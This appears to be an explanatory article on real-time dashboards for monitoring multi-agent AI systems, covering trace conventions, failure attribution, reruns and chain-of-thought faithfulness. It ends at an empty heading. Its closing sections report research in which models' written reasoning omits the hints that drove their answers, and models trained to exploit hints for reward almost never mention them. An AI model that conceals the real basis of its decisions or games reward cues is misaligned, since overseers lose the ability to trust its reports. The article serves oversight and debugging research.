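# Real-Time Dashboards for Multi-Agent AI: What They Show of Agents' Decisions and Interactions

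## What a dashboard records and what it infers

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and produces its next step from what it has read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for monitoring such programs, similarly describes agents as generative models that can access outside information and plan and carry out a task on their own. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and pass messages or files to each other.

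A dashboard is a screen that summarises the current and past activity of running agents for a person responsible for them. Engineers have monitored web servers and databases this way for decades, and agent dashboards use most of the same machinery, but they explain less. An ordinary server does what its code prescribes, so a record of its calls, read alongside the code, usually explains the outcome. An agent's code determines rather little, because a model chooses the next step and nobody can read the model's workings like a program. The record of calls therefore does not show why the agent made them, and any reasons the dashboard displays must come from another source.

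### From the agent to the screen

The data start with instrumentation, which is recording code that a programmer adds to the application. One line is enough for OpenAI's Python library, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by the database vendor Greptime. Every operation then emits a span, which OpenTelemetry's general introduction, *Traces*, defines as a unit of work. A span has a name, a start and end time, a status, its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that set it off. Further details are stored as attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value.

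An exporter sends the spans to a collector, which passes them to a program that stores and analyses them. That program groups the spans by trace identifier and uses their parent identifiers to arrange each group as a tree, with the parentless span as the root. Each tree is a trace, the time-ordered record of one run.

For this to work across several programs, each caller must pass its identifiers to whatever it calls. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and here the agent and the tool server used to produce separate traces with nothing connecting them. Greptime reports that the conventions have covered this case since version 1.39, but the traces are connected only when both sides pass the identifiers along. For work that waits in a queue, OpenTelemetry provides an optional "link" between traces.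 If one agent leaves a file and another picks it up an hour later, the trace will probably not show a connection between them unless a programmer added one.

The dashboard shows the tree as timelines, graphs and counts. Sentry's *Agents Dashboards*, the manual for a monitoring product for programmers, describes a display of agent runs over time, model calls, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), average response times and the time that 95% of runs stay under. Below these is a table of traces with errors and total cost. Clicking a trace opens its individual steps, including handoffs from one agent to another or to a human. The dashboard groups this data using labels that the programmer supplied. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, requires a conversation identifier on every span and asks for a unique name for each agent. Sentry also groups agents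 by name, so two agents with the same name would appear as one.

Graphs of a multi-agent system can represent different things. In *MyAG*, an open-source research framework (Zhang, 2026), the component graph describes which agents may use which tools or read each other's output, the workflow graph describes the order of execution and its conditions, and the search graph records what happened in a particular run. Zhang compares them to a program's variable declarations, its logic and its state while running. The workflow graph is one piece of the decision logic that a dashboard can display without guessing. In Zhang's example of a web-browsing system, a variable called "has_result" determines whether the system takes another action or writes its answer. Anyone can read this condition in the code, but the variable's value comes from a language model's output, and the code doesn't show how the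 model produced it.

### What the conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024 to standardise records of single model calls, and later extended the work to agents and tools. The resulting conventions are still a draft, so field names may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The table below gives the main fields in plain words, from the version 1 drafts that preceded the move. The fields for tool calls come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

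| Requirement | Agent call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Type of operation; model provider | Type of operation |
| Where it exists or applies | Agent's name, identifier, version and description; conversation; data source; model requested; class of error | Class of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered; tokens in and out; why the model stopped; settings such as temperature | Tool's name, type and description; identifier of the call |
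| Only if the operator opts in | Messages sent to the model; messages it returned; its standing instructions; the tools available to it | Arguments passed to the tool; result it returned |

The bottom row matters most for understanding a decision. The default settings leave out what the agent read, what it wrote and what it sent to a tool. The drafts cite storage costs, regulation and the need to keep operational data apart from user data, which are sensible reasons. But a dashboard on these settings can list every step of a run without showing any of what the agents exchanged.

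Greptime is more optimistic and argues that spans for agents open up the black box of agent reasoning. Its guide gives the example of a research agent whose trace begins with a model call followed by a web search, and labels the model call as the moment when the model decides to search. But this label is Greptime's interpretation. The span holds the model's name, two token counts, a duration, and a stop reason that amounts to "the model requested a tool". The trace shows that the model requested a search, but not what in the input led to the request. Version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model spends on reasoning, which helps explain the bill but doesn't show what the reasoning contained.

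### A refund with no errors

Suppose a retailer runs three agents for complaints. The intake agent summarises the customer's message, the policy agent looks up the rule and decides, and the payment agent pays. The retailer refunds the €6 delivery fee for late parcels and the full price for damaged goods. A customer writes that a parcel worth €80 arrived late, but the intake agent summarises the message as "arrived damaged".

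| Agent | Operation | Duration | Status | Text, if the retailer stores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Model call | 1.2 s | Green | "Arrived late" becomes "arrived damaged" |
| Policy | Tool call: find rule | 0.2 s | Green | Damaged goods: refund full price |
| Policy | Model call | 1.5 s | Green | "Approve €80 under the damage rule" |
| Payment | Tool call: send payment | 0.6 s | Green | €80 paid |

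Every status is green even though the retailer has overpaid by €74, and the monitoring did not malfunction. In OpenTelemetry, a span's status can be "Error", "Ok" or "Unset". The default is "Unset", which means that the operation finished without an error, while "Ok" appears only where a developer has marked the span as successful. A dashboard that shows everything except "Error" in green therefore shows that the four calls went through. The spans have no field for whether the refund was right, which depends on facts about the customer's parcel.

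When the text column is filled in, a careful reader can find the mistake in the first row. By default the column is empty, and the run looks like any correct refund. Even with the text, the last three rows are misleading on their own, because the policy agent applied the right rule to the summary it received. Failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and step that caused a run to fail, is easy with four rows but much harder with several hundred.

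### Four kinds of content

Most of the screen shows recorded actions, such as the intake agent calling a model or the payment agent sending €80. If the instrumentation works and covers every tool, these entries are facts, with small exceptions. For example, the recording software fills in the model provider from the information available to it and may name the wrong one, because many services offer the same interface as OpenAI and pass requests on to another company's model.

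An agent's stated reasons are a different kind of material. They include the policy agent's sentence about the damage rule and the reasoning that many models write out before they act, called the chain of thought. The dashboard can reproduce this text word for word, and the copy is then a factual record of what the model wrote. Researchers call the text faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. No log can settle whether a text is faithful, which is an empirical question.

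Explanations from outside come from someone or something other than the agent. They include summaries of long runs and scores from an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates other agents' work. The judge works from the trace, so it is unlikely to detect anything the trace lacks. It also scores only what it is set up to score. A judge that rates relevance could give the retailer's closing message, "Your refund is on its way", a high mark because the customer did ask for a refund. Replays are also explanations from outside, but they rest on an experiment in which an engineer restarts a run from an earlier point, changes one input and looks at what the agent does.

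The remaining kind is a reading from inside the model. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The OpenTelemetry drafts for agent and tool calls have no field for such readings, and a company that rents its model through an API usually has no access to the activations.

Dashboards tend to mix recorded and inferred data. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, a judge model's verdict appears as an event alongside the trace data. Greptime's sample trace shows a verdict of "relevant", with a score of 0.92, next to exact token counts. Sentry's cost figures, a more harmless example, are estimates based on token usage and list prices, but they look like measurements, as the score does. A reader who does not know where these numbers came from will probably trust the score of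 0.92, which is another model's judgment, as much as the logged count of 1,523 tokens.

### Testing an account by prediction

All of these materials can contribute to an account of how an agent decides, but comparing them requires a common standard. An agent's decision logic is whatever in the agent determines which action it takes on given inputs. An account approximates that logic to the extent that it predicts what the agent would do if its inputs changed. How plausible the account sounds, or how well it fits the one run on the screen, matters little.

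Two explanations of the €80 refund fit the trace. The policy agent may give large refunds for late parcels, or it may follow the intake agent's summary without using the customer's own words. Replaying the policy agent with the summary changed to "arrived late" and everything else the same can distinguish between them. The refund should stay at €80 if the first explanation is right and fall to €6 if the second is.

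The intake agent has to be tested separately. Perhaps its instructions offer three categories, "damaged", "wrong item" and "missing", and it files whatever fits none of them under "damaged". If so, it should also file a complaint about a rude courier as "damaged". An engineer can check this in a minute once someone has thought of it. Anyone reading the agent's standing instructions would think of it immediately, but the conventions leave those instructions out by default.

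Let A(x) be the action that the agent takes on input x and E(x) the action that the account predicts. Over n changed inputs, the account's score is the share of cases in which E(x) = A(x). If the policy agent approves 90 claims in 100, the uninformative account "it approves everything" already scores 90%, so a useful account has to score higher. The most informative inputs are those on which rival accounts disagree. A language model's output is also partly random. The drafts include a field for the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but they describe repeated results under the same seed as more likely, not certain. One replay per input is therefore weak evidence, and the comparison should be between frequencies over several runs.

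Replays also need a system that can return to an earlier state. Zhang's framework stores the states of a run and can resume from any of them. Zhang built this to let agents search among alternative paths, not to test explanations, but replays need the same mechanism. Resetting took 11.4% of the running time with a strategy that jumps often between states, and 1.3% with one that goes straight ahead. Replaying the retailer's payment agent would pay the customer a second time, so the engineer has to replace the payment service with a dummy, and the agent may behave differently with the dummy than with the real service.

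### Delay, cost and missing parts

"Real time" on a dashboard refers to the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen. Part of this delay comes from the span format, because a complete span includes an end time and so cannot exist until the operation is over. In Greptime's example, a model call takes 1.23 seconds. In Zhang's experiments with a web browser, average action times ranged from 1.0 seconds for scrolling to 7.8 seconds for deliberate waiting. The span for an agent's whole run closes last, possibly after minutes or hours. Batching spans before export, storing them and refreshing the screen add further delay. For the refund, even a few seconds is too long, because the payment follows the approval in less than one second. A person watching the screen learns of the payment too late to prevent it, unless the retailer has built in a pause before money leaves the account.

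Sending data to a dashboard quickly does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that in March exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A delay that long probably had more to do with slow recognition than with slow data transfer.

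More complete logs would help, but they are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, storing and processing the logs would cost too much to be practical. One reason is that an agent usually sends the whole history of the run to the model at every step. In Greptime's sample trace, the first call has 1,523 input tokens and the second has 2,841, of which 1,523 come from the provider's cache, so more than half of the second input repeats the first. If each step adds m tokens and the log stores every input in full, a run of n steps produces m × n(n+1)/2 tokens of log. At 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the log holds 5.05 million tokens for 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Storing only the additions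 avoids the repetition, but anyone who wants to see the model's full input at a given step must then reassemble it.

Automatic real-time checks add to the cost. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", models that screen outputs for violations of its policies, at first raised the cost of running the model by 23%. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the expensive analysis for what the light check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend monitoring agents heavily where the stakes are high and lightly elsewhere. They also point to network security, where operators log perhaps one data packet in 1,000, which is enough to show trends. If the retailer's agents make the same mistake 5,000 times, a sample at that rate will contain about five cases, but a single wrong refund has a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. A light check would be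 little better at catching that refund, since nothing about the run looks suspicious.

Money alone does not produce a complete record, because the data are usually split between companies. The retailer has records of its own calls, the model provider has records of whatever happened on its servers, and the payment company keeps its own log. Srikumar and Nguyen note the same problem for the bank, whose data are held by several actors who do not share them, and call for a common format covering the model, tools and data that an agent used. The OpenTelemetry drafts already provide part of such a format, but a common format does not give companies a reason to share their data.

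### Three audiences

Developers, managers and frontline staff all have reasons to look at these screens, but the data suit developers best. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* makes this argument about the fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, which let a developer identify exactly which software ran. The conventions offer nothing comparable for an auditor, who wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. In the refund case, a developer would look for the intake agent's version and the text of its input, and would find both if the retailer had switched on content capture.

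Managers are responsible for results and budgets, and often have no training in software. The manager of a complaints department needs to know how many refunds were issued under the wrong rule and what they cost. The dashboard shows the number of refunds, their average duration and an error rate of zero. Someone still has to compare a sample of payments with what the customers wrote to estimate how many refunds were wrong, because no trace includes that comparison.

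Frontline staff deal with individual cases. The employee who opens this customer's file wants to know whether the €80 is correct and, if the money has not yet gone out, how to stop it. She may well be the only one of the three who would notice that the customer never mentioned damage, but she needs to see the original message beside the summary to do so. Such messages are also the text that companies have most reason to restrict. Greptime notes that messages stored directly on the spans are visible to everyone with access to the traces. The conventions therefore recommend storing sensitive data in live systems separately, with its own access rules, and someone at the retailer has to decide whether the complaints desk gets access.

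## Finding the faulty agent in a long message history

Most multi-agent runs are much longer than the four-step refund example. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses two failed runs, one of 71 messages (6,368 words) and one of 90 messages (7,230 words).

Both runs came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system that also supplied many of the failed runs in other research on this problem. An orchestrator agent makes a plan and gives instructions to four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run code. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. One task was to find how many at bats (turns at batting) the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The right answer is 519, but the agents finished their work and returned a different number. This is a silent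 error, a wrong result that looks complete and triggers no warning.

### Rewinding a run and changing a message

Epperson and colleagues first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers saved all messages to one text file and read it after the run. A single task could produce 50 to more than 100 messages, and some, such as the output of a script an agent had written, were hard to understand even on their own. The developers wanted to be able to stop the agents midway, because the agents often made a reasonable plan, carried out the first steps correctly and then got stuck. Four of the five also complained about how long it took to try a new instruction for an agent, because they had to restart the run each time. Model output is also partly random, so the original error might not come back.

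AGDebugger, the tool that followed from these interviews, lists the messages and lets a developer pause the agents, send them a new message or move forward one message at a time. An overview beside the list shows the messages as a column of small rectangles, each coloured by type, sender or recipient. Clicking a rectangle opens its message.

AGDebugger can also rerun a conversation from an earlier point. Before each new message, it saves a checkpoint, a copy of every agent's state. The developer picks an old message and either edits it or leaves it unchanged, and AGDebugger restores the agents to that point and lets them continue. The new conversation appears in a second column beside the old one. A developer can use this to find out what would have happened if the orchestrator had told the web agent to sort the table of players first. Replaying the retailer's policy agent with a corrected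 summary is the same kind of experiment.

Fourteen people with experience of language models tested AGDebugger. Six of them had 15 minutes to look for errors in each of two failed runs, one with the full tool and the other with a version that lacked resets and the overview. On average, they read for about ten minutes before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, so the overview probably did little to help them find the errors, although a test with six people could easily miss a modest benefit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages.

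The other eight participants received a list of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. Two succeeded. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants edited a message near the start of the run. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other had them sort the table before reading it. Edits to later messages often had no visible effect, possibly because the model still had the whole earlier conversation in its input.

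Participants rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5, even though six of the eight failed with the tool. They said it helped them understand the agents, and it may well have, but the study did not measure whether their understanding was correct. Repairs also required detailed knowledge of the system. For example, some participants told the web agent to visit three websites before it answered, a reasonable request that failed because that agent can do only one thing per instruction. None of the eight changed an agent's standing instructions or its model, although AGDebugger allows both, and their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something.

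### Summaries in three layers

AGDebugger shortens the experiment, but the developer still has to read the message history. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that reading in *DiLLS*. They interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems and found that several took notes and reconstructed the agents' plans by hand. One regularly worked out whether the agents had followed the plan, because the log did not show this.

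The DiLLS tool sorts a run into three layers taken from Activity Theory, a psychological account of human behaviour. An activity serves a broad purpose, actions pursue goals within it, and operations are the concrete steps. At the retailer, settling the complaint would be the activity, deciding on the refund would be an action, and looking up the rule would be an operation.

| Layer | What the developer sees | Where it comes from |
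|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan and why the agents gave it up; its actions, marked completed, failed or not started; the agents involved; signs of progress | Agents' answers to questions about their own work; summaries |
| Action | The operations within one action, with their type, success or failure and a short result | Summaries and agents' answers |
| Operation | The full log entry, including tool use and web addresses | The log |

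DiLLS fills the upper layers by using structured prompts in ordinary language to ask the agents how they made or revised the plan, which actions are complete and whether the latest step brought progress. After the run, further processing condenses the goal and description of each operation. Sheng and colleagues call the questioning "natural language probing", but it is unrelated to probing a model's activations. The answers are the agents' own accounts of their work and can be wrong.

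In one case from the evaluation, the agents replaced their first plan with a second, found the same article as before, again failed to get the data from it, and marked this as progress. A participant opened the lower layers and concluded that the agents had not taken into account everything they had learned under earlier plans. The wrong mark was useful to her because the log was one click away, but a reader who looked only at the top layer would have no reason to doubt it.

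In the evaluation, 12 developers each examined two failed Magentic-One runs for 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with a baseline that had the same interface but showed a chronological log instead of the layers. Sheng and colleagues rotated four runs so that each appeared in both conditions. Developers reported an average of 2.25 failures with the baseline and 3.67 with DiLLS, and their confidence in their findings rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant. Developers also reported a lower mental load with DiLLS. The gains were clearest for poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice without an overview of the run.

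These are counts of reported failures, and the study had no answer key to check them against. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and asked participants to give evidence for each finding. Agreement between participants offers some indirect support. Three people examined each run in each condition, and all three found 58% of the failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the baseline. But the three also read the same machine-written summaries, so a mistake in a summary could have misled all of them in the same way. Higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy also rose, which the study could not measure.

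DiLLS also depends on a central orchestrator that knows the plan. Without one, no single agent can report on the whole run. Sheng and colleagues suggest that an observer agent could infer the upper layers from the log, but this would put one more interpretation between the reader and the events.

### Asking a model to name the culprit

A company could also ask a language model to identify from the log which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally defined this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a benchmark for it called Who&When.

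A long run usually contains several mistakes, and many of them do no harm. The definition therefore picks out the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, and leave everything before t unchanged. Call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

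Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after step t. The benchmark's human annotators applied it as a thought experiment, reading a log and judging which correction would have made the run succeed.

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems for individual questions, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, whose logs run from 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these cases by discussion.

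In the original tests, the best method for naming the faulty agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method, the best for finding the faulty step, was right in 14.2%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was better at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it read the log one entry at a time. On the short logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing. On the longest Magentic-One logs, all methods were close to 0%.

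Part of this weakness came from how the researchers presented the logs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *DoVer* and noticed that GPT-4o often named a step number higher than the last step in the log. Numbering the steps raised accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 21%, and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines raised it to 24%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

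| Judge | Tested by | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Zhang and colleagues | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | Zhang and colleagues | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps and guidelines | Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 35.5% | 59.2% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5, same prompt | Ma and colleagues | 62.4% | 45.8% | 59.2% | 23.6% |
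| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The rows come from different prompts and probably different selections of logs, so small gaps between them mean little. The percentages in the last three rows are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 Magentic-One logs. On 28 logs, 39.3% is 11 correct answers, and one more would add 3.6 points. The overall improvement is still too large to be due to chance. A current model usually names the right agent, but on the long logs it finds the exact step less than half the time.

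On the Magentic-One logs, the commercial models got 25% to 39% of steps right, while the small open models got at most 11%. Zheng and colleagues call this lead modest, but it seems large. More surprisingly, probes of the small models' activations found the right step more often than the models' written answers did. On short logs, the probe for Qwen 7B scored 47.6% and the best prompt scored 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that does not appear in their answers. That may be right, but the probes learned from labelled examples, so they could have picked up the annotators' habits, such as a preference for early steps.

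Other researchers train models for attribution. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that on long hand-crafted logs its model was more than three times as accurate as a language model that goes through the log step by step. StepFinder also ranks the suspicious steps, so a developer can check the first few instead of relying on one answer. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but the table excludes these figures because they come from a different benchmark.

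All of these tests begin with a run that is known to have failed. In half of Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the judge also had the correct answer to the original question. A live dashboard has neither piece of information. In the refund run, nobody would have a reason to look for the faulty agent until the customer or an accountant noticed the €80.

Zhang and colleagues' three judging methods were often wrong about individual runs, but when the verdicts were counted across all Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A monthly count of failures per agent may therefore be more reliable than a red mark on a single run. The count would still be misleading if the judge tends to blame a particular kind of agent.

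### Testing a suspect

A conclusion drawn from a log about which agent caused a failure is a guess until someone tests it. *DoVer* (from "do-then-verify"), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a system that runs such tests automatically.

The system divides the log into trials, each running from one plan to the next. For each trial, a language model identifies a suspected agent and step and gives a reason. It then writes a correction, which is either a clearer instruction from the orchestrator to another agent or a change to the plan. The system then restores the run to the suspected step, inserts the correction and lets the real agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

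In one case, the web agent had been scrolling aimlessly through NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. The correction told it to search only the entries for 1 to 7 August 2015 and to look for words such as "city lights". The agents then found the right picture and answered correctly, so the suspicion was justified. In another case, the model suspected that the web agent had failed to find a file with train passenger numbers, although the agent had already opened it. The agents followed the corrected instruction and failed again, which refuted the suspicion.

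A third common result is that the correction is sensible but the agents can't carry it out, so the test provides little evidence about the suspected cause. For example, the web agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article, but it could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, the system could solve three tasks that had previously been inconclusive.

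| Tasks | Failed tasks tested | Corrections tried | Reruns that succeeded | Suspicions left inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench web questions, from Who&When | 23 | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions, from Who&When | 25 | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 25 | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus school mathematics | 141 | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported |

The first three rows used Magentic-One and the last used a different agent framework. The success rates are the share of corrected reruns that succeeded, not the share of failed tasks repaired, because most tasks received several corrections. Ma and colleagues compared the GAIA result of 17.6% with two methods that have a model criticise the final answer and try to improve it. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failed tasks, which suggests that a correction has to be made near the original mistake.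 However, the comparison did not include reruns from the same point without a correction. Since model output varies, some failed runs would probably succeed on a second attempt anyway, and the repair rates include an unknown number of these.

### When several corrections work

Ma and colleagues also object to the idea of a single culprit. They reviewed the labels for 29 GAIA failures in Who&When and considered 14 of them doubtful, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several strategies in a row, and each attempt could have its own decisive mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, an orchestrator told the web agent to click a button that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen.

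GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Some of the answers marked wrong in the benchmark may therefore be defensible answers to cases with no single right answer. A newer model can't score much higher on such cases unless its choices happen to match the annotators' preferences.

The objection goes beyond uncertain labels, because Ma and colleagues observed that several different corrections can each repair the same failed run. However, they report how many reruns succeeded, not how many runs had more than one repair. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows for multiple repairs by selecting the earliest error. This gives one answer per run, but the choice is a convention, since an earlier mistake is not more responsible for the outcome just because it came first, if correcting a later one would also have been enough.

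In the refund case, the policy agent would have approved €6 if the intake agent's summary had said "arrived late". It could also have noticed the contradiction and approved €6 despite the wrong summary if it had read the customer's original complaint. Under the earliest-error rule, the intake agent is at fault. But the policy agent applied the correct rule to what it received, and a person at the retailer decided that it would receive only the summary. The fault could just as well lie with that decision, in which case no agent should be marked red.

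The failed run doesn't show which repair is better, so the retailer has to consider other complaints. Adding a category for late parcels to the intake agent's instructions uses few extra tokens and fixes this particular mistake. Letting the policy agent read every complaint would also catch summaries that are wrong in other ways, but it uses more tokens and gives another agent access to customers' messages.

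Testing one correction at a time can also fail when there are two real mistakes. Suppose the retailer's rule file wrongly promised the full price for late parcels too. With only the summary corrected, the policy agent would look up the faulty rule for late parcels and still approve €80. With only the rule file corrected, it would apply the rule for damaged goods and also approve €80. The refund would fall to €6 only if both were corrected. A system that tests one change at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both mistakes. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the summary would still count as decisive, because the definition assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right.

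A dashboard that marks one agent red hides these possibilities. Even by the benchmark's own labels, the methods with the best agent-level scores in the table pick the wrong agent in about one in three failed runs on short logs and one in five or six on Magentic-One's logs. A developer who trusts the mark may spend a day rewriting the intake agent's instructions when a change to the workflow would have prevented more errors. The dashboard would be more accurate if it showed a short list of possible corrections and what happened when someone tried them. For the refund, an entry could read "summary changed to 'arrived late': €6 in three of three reruns", followed by the result for the original complaint. The dashboard should label untested suspects as guesses.

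### Rerunning a system that has already acted

Such a list requires reruns, and an ordinary dashboard does not store enough data for them. Ma and colleagues could not use the logs published with Who&When, because a record of messages does not contain the agents' full state. They had to rerun the tasks and save checkpoints along the way. Adding checkpoints to the framework for the mathematics tasks took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's work. That was an easy case, because the agents only talked and calculated, leaving nothing outside the conversation to restore. Their method is also designed for agents that take turns. If agents work at the same time, or if the company cannot see inside the orchestrator, the engineer has to build more.

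For the 25 GAIA tasks from Who&When, trying 99 corrections three times each takes 297 reruns, or about 12 per failed task. A company could do this for a few important failures but probably not for every complaint.

The harder problem is that resetting the agents does not reset the world around them. AGDebugger can return the web agent to the page it was visiting and to roughly the same position on it, but it does not restore the scripts that were running on the page or anything that changed on the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough for debugging because the agents look at their situation again before they continue. But if the website has since changed its prices or sold its last ticket, the rerun tests the correction under different conditions. A reset also cannot recall emails that an agent has already sent.

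In the refund case, the developer can avoid most of this by stopping the rerun before the payment, because the mistake is already visible when the policy agent approves an amount. Many agents, however, act first and use the result to decide what to do next. They might write to a customer and wait for the reply, or place an order and adjust the next one to what arrives. To rerun these agents, someone has to simulate the customer or the supplier, and the test then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

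Epperson and colleagues conclude that developers can give agents more freedom where a reset is possible, but that irreversible actions need closer monitoring, a check before they happen or stricter limits. At the retailer, that check belongs just before the payment. A rerun after the payment can help prevent the next wrong refund, but the retailer still has to ask this customer to return €74.

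## Whether written reasoning shows how an agent decided

Reruns take time and money, so many dashboards instead show an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to explain why it acted. For the €80 refund, the dashboard would show the policy agent's sentence about the damage rule. That sentence is sensible and consistent with the payment, but this does not prove that the rule determined the amount.

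### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, even if it is not faithful to what produced the decision. Suppose the policy agent's input also includes the customer's status, and the agent approves full refunds more readily for "gold" customers. If its written reasoning mentions only the damage rule, the text is as plausible as before, but rerunning the agent without the status might produce a different refund amount. The sentence "gold customer, so approve €80" would be more faithful, though it would worry an auditor.

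A model's written reasoning can differ from how it decided because of the way it produces text. It writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole input as well as the text so far. The customer's status can therefore directly influence the amount the model approves, whether or not the reasoning has mentioned it. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding the final answer, and the reasoning matters only as far as it helps to reach that answer. Reasoning that leaves out a factor earns the same reward as complete reasoning if the answer is equally good.

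Researchers have observed for years that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work in which models justified answers that really came from superficial cues in the question. In other tests, models could still reach the right answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, so the answer cannot always have depended on the written reasoning.

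Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", but supports it with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is probably an afterthought. Each can look normal until the two answers are compared, and a dashboard shows only one run at a time.

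### The hint experiment

Measuring faithfulness is difficult because researchers usually do not know the real cause of an answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got around this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated their experiment with more models, in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
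2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to one option. The hint may be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, or a line of data that lists C in an answer key.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changes to the option in the hint.
4. A classifier checks whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

Let S be the set of cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and M the set of cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

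F = |S ∩ M| / |S|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the hinted option on 40 of them. If it mentions the hint in its reasoning for 10 of those 40, the rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, even if the model mentioned the hint and rejected it. A few of the 40 switches might have happened by chance rather than because of the hint. If four did, and the model rightly didn't mention the hint in those cases, the corrected rate is 10/36, or about 28%.

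Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. These results are from 2025, and both companies have since replaced those models. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

### Results from 2026

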